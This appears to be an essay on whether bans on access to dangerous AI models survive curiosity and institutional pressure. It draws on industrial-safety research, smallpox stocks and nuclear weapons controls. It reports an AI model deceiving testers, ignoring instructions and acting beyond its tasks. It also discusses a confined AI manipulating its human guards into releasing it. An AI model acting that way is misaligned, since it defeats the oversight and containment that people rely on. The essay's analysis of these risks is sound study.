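# Whether bans on access to dangerous AI systems hold under curiosity and institutional pressure

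## What an access prohibition is and what counts as breaking it

An access prohibition is an order that forbids named people, or everyone, from using, running or coming into contact with a given AI system. When an AI company decides that a model it has trained is too dangerous to use, the easiest step it can take is to issue such an order to its staff. Governments also issue them to their own agencies, and ordinary employers issue them to office workers.

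There are roughly three views on banning access to dangerous AI systems. Some expect curiosity, deadlines and competition to lead people to break a ban. Others expect people to obey it as long as somebody enforces it. A third group would replace a total ban with supervised access for vetted people. Much of the evidence on whether people follow safety rules comes from older dangerous industries such as railways, oil platforms and nuclear power.

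### Models that stay inside the company

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing hardware can run the model without its developer's consent. Copying the weights leaves the original in place, so a theft may go unnoticed, and if the developer deletes its own copy, any others remain. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, delayed training its next model by at least six weeks in late 2026. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend), and that no security incident had prompted the delay.

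Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model that it has not released. Staff test the model, write code with it and use it for experiments, so a model closed to the public can still be in use all day inside the company. Mills (2026) reports in *AI employees sound alarm* that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that their employees are arguing over whether to release such models at all. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

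Most of the restrictions on AI models that made headlines in autumn 2026 applied to the public, not to staff. In September, OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). Its researchers had already been using the model, and in internal testing they reportedly found that it ignored instructions, tried to deceive them and acted beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026). Two days after the CBS report, Google said it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now (AFP, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). As reported,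 none of these decisions barred employees from access.

Anthropic has come closer to an access prohibition with an experimental waiting period that bans one use of a new model. Lotz writes that after training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable.

Even a ban this small needs a line that staff can recognise. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describing the use of AI to improve AI as a broad spectrum. At one end, models write code for filtering data, as they have done at AI companies for years. At the other, a model builds its own successor with no human involved. The order needs to specify whether an engineer who asks the new model on day five to tidy up a data filter is doing forbidden research or housekeeping.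 Otherwise, nobody can say whether the engineer broke the ban.

A waiting period works only if staff obey it. Lifland, who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, estimates that a 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid automation. He estimates that the six-week training delay would add only two or three days. Amodei has also proposed a law that would set a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, and let the government block internal deployments outright. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), lists developers' willingness to hold a model back "when something looks wrong" among the factors that determine whether people lose control of it.

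### Four things that people call a ban

The word "ban" covers four different measures. An order is only an instruction. A permission setting in a computer system stops certain accounts from opening the model. A physical or network barrier keeps the weights where most people cannot reach them, on machines in a locked room or off the network. Removal means deleting the model or never building it. The table shows who can break each.

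| Measure | A curious individual | A manager | The whole institution | An outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Yes, alone and at once | Yes, by assigning work that needs the model | Yes, by ignoring or reinterpreting it | Usually not bound by it |
| Permission setting | Only with someone else's account or help | Often, by getting an administrator to change it | Yes | Only through an insider's account or a technical fault |
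| Physical or network barrier | Rarely alone | Only with the people who run the barrier | Yes, since it holds the keys | Only by intrusion or with inside help |
| Removal | Only if a copy survives | Only if a copy survives | Yes, by training the model again | Yes, with an earlier copy or a model of their own |

With each row of the table, fewer people can break the ban by themselves, but the institution's column hardly changes. A company that restricts access to its own model can lift the restriction, and only external constraints can prevent that: a law, a contract, or a regulator with inspectors. So evidence that access controls stop curious employees tells us little about whether the board will keep those controls when a competitor pulls ahead. Even deletion works only if it removes every copy of the weights.

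### Errors and violations

Forbidden contact with an AI system can be accidental or deliberate, and only deliberate contact is disobedience. The psychologist James Reason began to study this difference after the Chernobyl reactor explosion of 1986. The planners of the test under way at the time had made mistakes, and an operator had made one serious slip, letting the power fall too low. But the operators had also deliberately departed from safe operating procedure, and the word "error" did not fit that. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, Reason (2008) describes violations as usually deliberate but not malevolent, meaning that the person intends to break the rule but not to cause harm. *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (1999), from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, makes a similar distinction. It defines an error as an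 unintended action or decision that departs from an accepted standard and ends badly, and a violation as a deliberate deviation from a rule or procedure. An employee who picks a forbidden model from a menu has therefore made an error if they did it by accident and committed a violation if they did it knowingly.

Spies and saboteurs also break rules, but their motives and the remedies are different. In *Human factors*, Australia's offshore energy regulator, NOPSEMA, treats sabotage as a matter for discipline and most other violations as well-intentioned attempts to finish or simplify a task.

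Reason and the HSE both divide violations into routine, situational and exceptional ones. The laboratory examples below are invented.

- A routine violation has become the normal way of working in a group. Reason compares it to the muddy track across a park that walkers prefer to the architect's path, and he puts it down to clumsy procedures and to surroundings where breaking a rule rarely brings punishment and keeping it rarely brings reward. In a study of Dutch railways that the HSE cites, 95% of the workforce thought they could not finish on time if they followed all the rules. *Invented example:* a team's test scripts call the forbidden model by default, new colleagues copy the scripts, and after two months nobody on the team thinks about the order.

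- A situational violation comes from a job that people cannot do, or cannot do in time, within the rules. British Rail forbade its shunters to stand between wagons while an engine was pushing them together. Some couplings were too short to connect at any other moment, so the shunters stood there, and each year some of them died. *Invented example:* a safety team has until Friday to build a filter for the forbidden model's harmful answers, and it cannot test the filter without running the model.

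- An exceptional violation is rare and happens when something has already gone wrong. Reason tells of pipeline inspectors who knew that they should radio for help and stay out of a gas-filled pit, and who jumped in after a collapsed partner. *Invented example:* a public model fails at three in the morning, and the engineer on call starts the stronger, forbidden one to find the fault.

Reason adds a category missing from the HSE's list, optimising violations, which serve a personal goal unrelated to the task. Examples include speeding for pleasure, or a ship's officer steering close to another vessel to show off. A researcher who opens the forbidden model just to see how clever it is would fit this category, but only loosely, since Reason was writing more about thrills and boredom than about curiosity.

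His explanation of situational violations carries over to AI more easily. Managers add a prohibition after each accident, so the range of permitted actions shrinks, while the range of actions the job requires may not. A laboratory creates the same mismatch when it forbids its strongest model but keeps the deadlines it set with that model in mind. Breaking a rule out of necessity can also become a habit, because people discover that the forbidden way is easier. *Human error and non compliance*, from the oil and gas industry group HPOG, lists violations for the real or assumed benefit of the employer as a separate type. A manager who uses a forbidden model to keep up with a competitor commits this type of violation.

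Reason reports a study of 182 operators on a North Sea platform that tried to measure what drives violations. Four factors accounted for 64% of the variation in rule-breaking: whether workers expected to break rules, whether they had the opportunity, how competent they felt, and how well the work was planned. A rival model based on detection and punishment accounted for 20%, and adding it to the four factors raised the total only to 67%. Reason concludes that closer supervision brings marginal gains. That seems too strong. A worker's expectation that he will break rules is nearly the same as what the study set out to predict. And if the operators all worked under much the same supervision, it could not have explained much of the difference between them, even if it strongly affected them all.

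### Contact that is not a violation

A person violates an access prohibition if they make contact that the order forbids and they knew, or should have known, about the order. Three other situations can look like violations but are not.

An exception is contact that the person with authority over the order allowed in advance, for example through a waiver for a named team or a phase-out period for existing use. A waiver signed after the event does not undo the violation, and a manager without authority over the order cannot grant one. Any judgment on the US military's ban on Claude depends heavily on this distinction between an exception and a violation.

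Slow compliance is a separate case, in which people carry out the order but more slowly than its author hoped, perhaps because the system is built into dozens of tools and somebody has to find them all. Delay alone is not a violation if the order sets no deadline or the deadline has not passed. It becomes a violation if people knowingly keep using the system after the deadline without an exception.

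Cases of honest ignorance are harder to classify, and the safety literature treats them inconsistently. Petrochemical workers told researchers that they sometimes skipped a procedure because they did not know it existed. HPOG counts a misunderstood rule as a type of non-compliance. The HSE defines violations as deliberate, yet it lists new workers who do not realise that the group's habits are wrong among the causes of routine violations. Many of these cases can be settled by asking whether the person should have known about the rule, so an engineer who forgot a briefing on the ban is responsible but a contractor whom nobody told is not. AI complicates this further because one company's product may run on another company's model with no on-screen notice, so an employee can use a forbidden system in good faith.

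### The counting problem

Press reports alone cannot show how often bans fail, because only broken bans make news and the failure rate also depends on the total number of bans. Reporters wrote about the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations, but not about the people who had no permission and left it alone. Ten broken bans collected from the press could be ten out of twelve, in which case most failed, or ten out of a thousand, in which case 99% held.

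Undetected violations distort the count in the opposite direction. Reason thinks the Chernobyl operators, and the crew of a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, had probably broken rules before with impunity. Nobody had cause to record those occasions. He also judges from experience, not from a count, that compliance with good rules is likely to be the largest single category of behaviour in any moderately successful organisation.

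A ban is also more likely to be broken when it covers more people. If each of *n* people independently breaks it with probability *p*, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at one in a thousand, that chance is 2% for a ban on 20 people and 99% for a ban on 5,000, even though each person is equally likely to obey. Whether a single breach means the ban has failed depends on the danger. One stolen copy of the weights may be enough to defeat the ban's purpose, while one employee's idle question to the model may do no harm.

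Better evidence comes from studies that start with everyone under a rule and measure how many kept it. Reason cites one such survey of 4,000 people at a petrochemical plant in north-west England. Use of written procedures was 80% for safety-critical and quality-critical jobs, 30% for problem-solving and 10% for maintenance work. The figures are self-reported and concern instructions for doing a job rather than orders to stay away from something, so the percentages do not transfer to AI laboratories. They do show that compliance within one plant varied eightfold with the type of work.

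## The case that prohibitions give way

There are three arguments for expecting bans to fail, two of them drawn from studies of industrial accidents. The first is that organisations drift past their own safety limits without noticing. The second is that extra safeguards create new ways for things to go wrong. The third is that in a large workforce, someone will eventually break almost any rule.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

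The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets had let hot gas through. Each joint had two, a primary ring and a backup. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported later that year, found that O-rings had been coming back damaged since the second shuttle flight. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings.

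| Date | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Kept flying, and did not raise it at the top-level review before the next launch |
| December 1982 | The backup ring might not seal if the primary failed | Reclassified the joint as lacking a dependable backup, then waived the rule that required one |
| February 1984 | Two primary rings had eroded on one flight | Accepted some erosion, calculating that it could not exceed 0.090 inches and that a ring missing 0.095 would still seal |
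| January 1985 | After the coldest launch so far, there was soot behind primary rings and heat damage to a backup | Judged the condition undesirable but acceptable |
| June 1985 | A primary ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup had eroded too | Imposed a "launch constraint", then waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last |

The accepted depth of erosion had risen from zero to 0.090 inches in a little over two years, with a safety margin of about 5%. The ring that lost 0.171 inches should have discredited the calculation. Instead, engineers decided that the ring could never have sealed and that the leak test had been too weak to catch it, so they strengthened the test and carried on.

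The commission blamed managers for knowingly breaking rules to keep to the schedule. In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) writes that she began her study with the same belief and had to give it up. She examined the three most controversial alleged violations and found that NASA's rules allowed all three. The commissioners had taken "waiving" a launch constraint to mean ignoring it, but at NASA a waiver was a signed record that engineers had done an extra review and allowed an exception.

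In her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan called the process the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to accept repeated departures from a safety rule because nothing bad has followed. She found the same five steps in launch after launch. Engineers saw a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence and officially accepted the risk, and then the shuttle flew. Each safe return set a precedent, so engineers compared the next damaged ring with the damage they had already accepted rather than with the original design. Senior managers were badly placed to notice because they saw so little of the evidence. Engineers argued all day over thick packages of charts at the lowest level of the pre-launch review, but had only two pages and ten minutes to present their case at the top level.

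NASA's waivers were authorized exceptions, so its rules weakened without anyone breaking them. A laboratory's access ban could lose its force in the same way, and an audit that counted violations would not detect the change. Suppose the laboratory forbids access to a model, then grants five people a waiver to test a safety filter. Nothing goes wrong, so the next waiver covers thirty people, and the one after that has no end date.

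Vaughan seems to go too far in saying that engineers and managers agreed about the risk until the eve of the launch. She reads the word "catastrophe" in a 1985 memo by the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly as a routine label from NASA's system for ranking failures. But Boisjoly also wrote in that memo, which the Presidential Commission quotes, of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight. His colleague Robert Ebeling thought that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals, and testified that he had said so, though "not to the right people". If some staff saw the danger clearly and the drift continued anyway, a laboratory cannot count on one alert employee to keep its ban from failing.

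Hindsight is a more general problem. Vaughan accuses the commission of it because, of the 15 working engineers who took part in the teleconference on the eve of the launch, it called only the seven who had opposed launching. Her own study is open to the same objection, since she too chose NASA after the explosion. Starting from a disaster has the same flaw as counting broken bans in the press, because it leaves out the organisations that explained away similar warnings without a disaster, or that stopped in time. NASA itself often stopped; it delayed Challenger's last flight three times, and the booster engineers who argued against that launch had earlier brought about a two-month delay.

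The loss of Columbia in 2003 makes the pattern harder to dismiss. The shuttle broke up after insulating foam struck its wing, and engineers had grown used to foam strikes much as they had to damaged O-rings. In *System Effects*, Vaughan traces the repetition partly to reforms that NASA did not fully carry out. The Challenger commission had asked for a safety office with direct authority over the whole agency, but NASA left its centres' safety offices dependent on funding from the activities they were checking. Two accidents at one agency are still a small sample. Vaughan, who worked on the staff of the Columbia investigation, also notes that people tend to overlook the mistakes the reforms prevented.

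### Pressure towards the edge

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed a general mechanism for this kind of drift in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictures people working in a space bounded by bankruptcy, unacceptable workload and unsafe work. Managers avoid bankruptcy by cutting costs, and workers avoid overload by finding easier ways to do the job. Both move the work towards the safety boundary. People also vary how they work from day to day, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules, and the variations that save money or effort tend to survive. Unless something counters this drift, the work will very likely end up at the limit of safety, and sometimes beyond it.

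Layers of protection can hide this movement. If a plant has several safeguards against the same accident, a shortcut that breaks one of them has no visible effect and looks harmless. The actual risk depends on whether people in other departments have kept their own safeguards in place, which the person taking the shortcut cannot see. In Rasmussen's analysis of the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, people in different parts of the business had made separate decisions about the ship's stability, passenger numbers, docking and timetable. Each was trying to save time or money, and nobody saw how the decisions combined.

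He thinks safety campaigns can counter these pressures, but only while they last. By that reasoning, a memo forbidding the use of a model loses its effect once managers stop mentioning it, while the deadlines that make the model tempting recur every month.

Rasmussen offers a way of thinking about accidents but does not estimate how often or how fast organisations drift. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a computer simulation. This is a useful check that his conclusion follows from his assumptions, but it does not show how many real workplaces fit them. Bans partly fit his remedy, which is to make the limits of safe work visible and let people practise near them. An order that forbids all use of a named model sets a much clearer limit than a tolerance in thousandths of an inch, but it leaves no room to practise.

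### Safeguards that cause accidents

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, developed his theory of accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties, which Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, define as follows:

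- Interactive complexity is the potential for parts of a system to affect one another in ways that nobody planned, so that operators cannot see what is happening or cannot immediately understand it.
- Tight coupling means that the parts depend on one another so closely that a change in one rapidly affects many others.

In a system with both, small faults combine in unexpected ways, and the trouble spreads before anyone works out what is wrong. Perrow calls this a "normal" accident because it comes from the nature of the system, though it may still be very rare.

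The theory implies that extra rules and safeguards can make a system less safe, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. Dulac and her colleagues cite the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, partly melting the core. Similarly, shuttle engineers raised the pressure of the leak test to be sure that the O-rings would seal, but the higher pressure blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. As they raised the pressure on one type of joint from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%, according to the Presidential Commission. Engineers knew about the holes but kept the higher pressure because they wanted a test they could trust.

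Safeguards around a forbidden AI model could misfire in similar ways. A monitoring system needs administrators, who may need some access to the model themselves. A rule against starting the model can conflict with an older rule that staff must test every backup. But this is an argument against adding more and more safeguards, and as Dulac and colleagues object, Perrow considers only safeguards that add redundancy. Engineers can also remove a hazard or separate the parts of a system, which often makes it simpler. For example, a laboratory can delete its spare copies of the weights so that it has fewer to guard.

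Perrow's theory also covers less of the problem than its reputation suggests. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) reserves the term "normal accident" for accidents that happen although everyone is trying very hard to be safe. Perrow excludes Chernobyl and Fukushima because he blames them on management failures; Fukushima's owner had chosen to ignore warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. An employee who knowingly opens a forbidden model is not trying very hard to be safe either. So normal accident theory can explain how people might come into contact with a forbidden system by accident, but it explains little about disobedience. Perrow advises abandoning a system if it could cause a catastrophe and nobody can break it into safer parts. That is a case for never building the model, and it gives little support to building it and then locking it away.

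Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, complains that the theory applies to very few accidents and that its concepts are badly defined. The theory is also hard to falsify, for two reasons given in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*: a long record without a normal accident never rules out a future one, and an analyst can often draw the boundary of "the system" so that a given accident counts or does not. For example, Perrow expected in 1984 that a major nuclear disaster would happen within ten years. Chernobyl exploded two years later, but by his own account it was the wrong kind of accident to support the theory. High-reliability theorists reject Perrow's pessimism altogether, and the political scientist Scott Sagan later tested their views against his.

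### The odds of a single breach

The argument from numbers needs no theory of organisations. The formula for the chance of at least one breach also covers bans that last for years. Let *p* now be one person's chance of breaking the ban in any one year, and *N* the number of people times the number of years. If people act independently, everyone keeps the ban with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one violation is whatever remains:

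1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If a company bans 500 employees from using a model for three years, and each has a 0.1% chance of breaking the ban in any given year, the chance that nobody breaks it is 0.999^1,500, or about 22%. The chance of at least one violation is therefore about 78%. Each employee has only a 0.3% chance of breaking the ban over the three years, so it will probably fail at least once even if nearly everyone is trustworthy.

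The 78% depends heavily on *p*, and the value of 0.001 is assumed, not measured. With *p* at 0.0001 the chance of a violation falls to 14%, and at 0.01 a violation is practically certain. Experiments on curiosity are only indirect evidence for the right value. The formula also assumes that one person can break the ban alone, which a two-person rule is meant to prevent.

The other doubtful assumption is that employees act independently. Colleagues share managers, deadlines and competitors. Rasmussen makes this point about industrial disasters, which he says do not come from "a coincidence of independent failures", because the same commercial pressure acts on everyone. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a race with a rival raises every employee's *p* to 0.01 for all three years, and a 90% chance that *p* is zero. The average is still 0.001, but the chance of any violation drops from 78% to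 about 10%. If the race does happen, the company should expect around 15 violations. When people share a pressure, the simple formula can overstate the chance that a ban will be broken at all and understate how many times it might be broken.

The risk may also be concentrated in very few people. If 499 employees would never access the model and the last has a 50% chance of accessing it each year, the average is again 0.001, but the chance of a violation over three years is 87.5%. *p* may also change over time. If employees see colleagues break the ban unpunished and *p* doubles each year from 0.001, the three-year chance is 97%. We would expect roughly this pattern from Vaughan's account, in which each departure that ends well makes the next one easier.

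### When the hazard can talk

Writers on AI point out that an AI, unlike the O-rings that accident researchers studied, might persuade an engineer to waive a safety rule. In *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy considers how to confine a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human. He treats the human guards as a weak point because the AI might manipulate them, and he offers his confinement protocol as a way to delay harm, without promising to prevent it permanently. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, ran a handful of role-playing exercises in which he played a confined AI and volunteers played its guards. Some of the volunteers agreed to let it out, though a few volunteers in a game are weak evidence about trained staff.

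If Yampolskiy is right about the guards, *p* rises as people have more contact with the system. That casts doubt on any plan to keep a dangerous model running under human guard. It is a weaker objection to a ban that keeps everyone away from the model, because the model would have nobody to persuade.

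## The case that enforced prohibitions hold

There has been no known case of smallpox since 1978, and by 1984 only two laboratories still had permission to keep the virus. The United States has built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, and none has exploded by accident or without orders. People who expect bans on AI systems to hold can point to these records as evidence that a prohibition can last for decades if somebody enforces it.

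### Dangerous work with few accidents

In the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, noticed that some organisations doing hazardous work had far fewer accidents than Perrow's theory of "normal" accidents led them to expect. They began studying US Navy aircraft carriers, American air traffic control and the Californian power company Pacific Gas and Electric, and the psychologist Karl Weick soon joined them. Their work became known as high-reliability theory, which holds that some organisations can run dangerous technology for long periods with very few failures, through training, redundancy and culture.

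Aircraft carriers were the most surprising case. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes ships whose young, inexperienced crews turn over almost completely about every forty months. Four engines help stop each plane, and before it lands separate teams set them for its weight and speed. By April 1987 the carrier Enterprise had recorded 250,000 landings, or about a million settings, with no reported loss of an aircraft to a setting error. Experienced crew members guessed that the whole US fleet had made six or seven serious errors of this kind in twenty years.

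The researchers give much of the credit to redundancy. As many as a dozen people may be listening while the crew calls out the settings, and they react to anything that sounds wrong. Roberts's *Advancing Organizational Reliability* also describes a buddy system in which a second crew member watches the first. Senior officers make the routine decisions, but in an emergency whoever has the expertise decides, whatever their rank. Even the most junior sailor on deck has a duty to stop flights on seeing danger, and nobody punishes a false alarm.

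Training never stops on the ship, which struck the researchers as "one gigantic school". When the Navy cut one carrier's preparation by two weeks to save money, the risks to its crew visibly increased. Weick's later work put more weight on small failures. The University of Michigan's *Managing the Unexpected* advises businesses to have managers encourage staff to report errors, because a lapse in one place may be a sign of weakness elsewhere.

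Culture is a less certain explanation for the safety of air traffic control, which Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) attribute to its design in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. Engineers divided the sky into sectors, limited the handovers between them and left enough space between aircraft for controllers to correct a mistake in time. If Leveson and colleagues are right, a laboratory might improve safety more by keeping a dangerous model on separate machines than by teaching its staff to be vigilant.

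High-reliability theory also fits access prohibitions less well than its optimism suggests, because it describes people who work with a hazard every day, whereas a ban tells people to stay away from it. As Leveson and colleagues summarise it, the theory even allows for some rule-breaking, since front-line workers may need to get round "foolish" rules to keep things safe. That could be sensible on a flight deck, but a researcher who thinks a model ban is foolish could use the same reasoning to ignore it.

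A later study of four nuclear power plants by the sociologist Mathilde Bourrier found that staff at some plants often departed informally from the rules, while staff at others seldom did. Bourrier (2011), in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, attributes the difference to how the plants were organised, and concludes that "some organizational designs are more transgression prone than others." This supports the optimists' main claim, that rule-breaking depends heavily on things an organisation can change.

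Roberts acknowledges a selection problem in the original research. The Berkeley group chose organisations that it already considered reliable, so it could not show that less reliable ones lacked the same habits. Vaughan had the reverse problem because she began with a disaster. The group also studied only parts of organisations, and a company can be careful in one department and careless in another. Roberts's list of reliability failures includes the 2010 explosion of a Pacific Gas and Electric gas pipeline in San Bruno, California, which killed eight people.

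Good habits can also disappear quickly. In 2001 the US submarine Greeneville surfaced into a Japanese training ship off Hawaii, killing nine people. Two crew members had not questioned their captain's actions, though their jobs required it. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2003), which draws lessons from such cases for hospitals, describes a culture of reliability that broke down within hours.

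### Smallpox

The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977. The following August, Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, fell ill with the disease and died in September. Her darkroom was above a laboratory where the virologist Henry Bedson studied the virus. A government inquiry led by Reginald Shooter criticised the laboratory's safety practices and concluded that the virus had probably travelled through a service duct. Experts disputed that route, and a court acquitted the university of breaking safety law.

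Parker's smallpox infection was an accident at Bedson's authorised laboratory, not a violation of a ban on access, and she had not sought out the virus. But the World Health Organization (WHO) wanted fewer laboratories to keep smallpox, and Bedson's was due to close at the end of 1978, so he had stepped up his experiments to finish them in time. A phase-out period gives people a reason to do as much of the dangerous work as they can before a ban begins. An AI company that announces when it will end access to a model should expect a similar rush.

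By the mid-1970s, about 75 laboratories had told the WHO that they held smallpox. Over the next few years, nearly all destroyed their stocks or handed them over. By 1984 the only authorised collections were at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and at an institute in Moscow, whose stock Russia moved to the Vector laboratory in Siberia in 1994. WHO teams inspect both sites regularly, and a WHO committee reviews proposed research. The WHO's member states agreed in 1996 to destroy these last stocks in 1999, but they postponed the destruction and have still not carried it out.

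In July 2014, staff clearing a cold-storage room on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health in Bethesda, Maryland, found six sealed vials of smallpox virus. The vials dated from around the 1950s and were stored among hundreds of other old samples. The CDC determined that virus from two of them could still grow, and it destroyed all six in 2015.

The smallpox vials in Bethesda were missing from the records. Keeping them there violated the ban, but nobody seems to have known about them, so nobody had decided to defy it. The institution is harder to excuse than its staff. More obedient employees would not have helped, but a thorough inventory of the freezers would have found the vials decades earlier.

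The most serious known violation was by a government. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, moved to the United States in 1992 and later said that the Soviet Union had produced smallpox by the ton for use in weapons. If his account is right, it did so while publicly supporting eradication and keeping one of the two authorised stocks, and it broke the 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons. WHO inspections of the official collection did not expose the programme.

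So the smallpox ban has an excellent record against curious or careless individuals but a poor one against a determined state. Still, a prohibition can prevent the intended harm even if not everyone obeys it. The Bethesda vials harmed nobody because they stayed sealed, and there has been no confirmed case of anyone catching smallpox from an unauthorised stock since 1978.

### The two-person rule for nuclear weapons

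A two-person rule bars anyone from reaching a dangerous item without a second authorised person taking part. The US military adopted it for nuclear weapons during the early Cold War, when officials worried about what a single disturbed or disloyal serviceman might do. A 1958 study led by Fred Iklé at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, recommended that arming a weapon take at least two people. Each must understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In the control centres for Minuteman missiles, the two launch keys are too far apart for one officer to turn both.

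If each member of a pair would break the rule on one occasion in a thousand, and they decide independently, both will break it on one occasion in a million. But if the same commander pressures them both, or they share the same mistaken belief, the chance that both break it could be close to one in a thousand.

A shared mistake of this kind happened in August 2007, when airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber. The crew flew them to Barksdale in Louisiana, believing they were not nuclear. The political scientist Scott Sagan describes the flight in The American Scholar's *On the Brink*. The plane stood on runways for more than 24 hours without the special guards that nuclear weapons require. Nobody checked the missiles properly, because everyone assumed that someone else would. If the plane had got into trouble, its pilots would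 not have followed the emergency procedures for nuclear weapons.

The pilots did not knowingly break any rule. The people responsible for checking the missiles came closer to a violation, because they should have known what they were handing over. The two-person rule offered little protection, because two people who both think a missile is harmless will help each other move it. As with the vials in Bethesda, control of the warheads failed because the people around them did not know what they had.

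### Sagan's test of the two theories

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan compared high-reliability theory with Perrow's theory, using declassified records of US nuclear operations. He chose a case that should have favoured high-reliability theory. There had never been an accidental nuclear war or detonation, American leaders gave high priority to preventing one, and military units were disciplined and isolated from ordinary life. Sagan then examined particular episodes in detail to see whether the practices its proponents recommended were present and whether they had made the weapons safer.

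Sagan found many close calls. Some involved deliberate rule-breaking: Air Force officers tampered with missiles so that they could launch them without orders, and an unstable pilot switched on both arming switches for the nuclear bombs on his aircraft. Others involved people doing their jobs. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) recounts one such case from Sagan's book. When the Cuban missile crisis began in 1962, an Atlas missile at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California was ready for a test launch. The Air Force fitted nuclear warheads to other missiles at the base, then launched the test missile on schedule, with little thought for how it might look to the Soviet Union.

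In Sagan's best-known example, the Air Force kept a bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, as a backup. If the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked it. In January 1968, a B-52 on this duty crashed near the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If it had hit the radar, commanders would have lost contact with both at once and might have taken the accident for an attack.

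Sagan's conference paper *Limits of safety* argues that extra safety devices in a complex organisation often share hidden weaknesses, so one event can disable several of them. Because the parts are tightly coupled, the failure then spreads quickly. People also protect their own units' interests, which makes it harder to learn from near-accidents. The book concludes that backups, discipline and learning from mistakes had not made the arsenal safe, and that a serious accident would eventually happen unless the US radically changed how it deployed its weapons.

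La Porte replied in 1994 with "A Strawman Speaks Up". He and Rochlin disputed whether Sagan had described their theory correctly. According to Bourrier, La Porte saw the theory as a continuation of Perrow's work rather than a competitor to it, but Perrow disagreed. Perrow also accused the Berkeley researchers of getting too close to the people they studied, though his own evidence had the opposite weakness. He and Sagan worked from documents, many written after something had gone wrong, while the Berkeley group observed routine operations.

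Leveson and colleagues point out that Sagan's near-misses fit both theories, because either luck or strong defences could have kept each mistake from becoming a disaster. If the chance of an accidental detonation had been 1% every year, the country would still have had about a 45% chance of getting through 80 years without one. At 5% a year, that chance falls to under 2%. The clean record is therefore good evidence against a very high risk, but it is not enough to establish whether the risk was acceptably low.

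Sagan's argument about redundancy also has limits. In a later debate about security at nuclear plants, he warned that adding guards could make the plants less secure. Bunn's *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* cites interviews suggesting that extra security had caused some such problems at American plants after the attacks of September 2001. But Bunn replies, and Sagan accepts, that this is a reason to think carefully about the number of guards and doesn't show that adding more has no benefit. The same reasoning applies to adding a second lock to an AI model.

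In judging access prohibitions, I give the deliberate violations more weight than the accidents. The violations show, without any theory of complex systems, that trained, disciplined people who understood the danger still broke nuclear rules. Yet none of those violations caused a detonation. Sagan's history therefore undermines the hope that enforcement will stop every violation, but enforcement might still keep violations rare and contain the ones that happen.

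### What AI laboratories lack

The conditions that helped with smallpox and nuclear weapons are mostly weaker for AI models.

| Condition | Smallpox virus | US nuclear weapons | AI model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making another | Needs live virus and a skilled laboratory | Needs rare materials and specialised factories | Needs only access to a copy |
| Commercial value | Almost none | No legal market | Potentially enormous |
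| Need for daily use | Very little research | Storage and readiness, not detonation | Staff may want the model for ordinary work |
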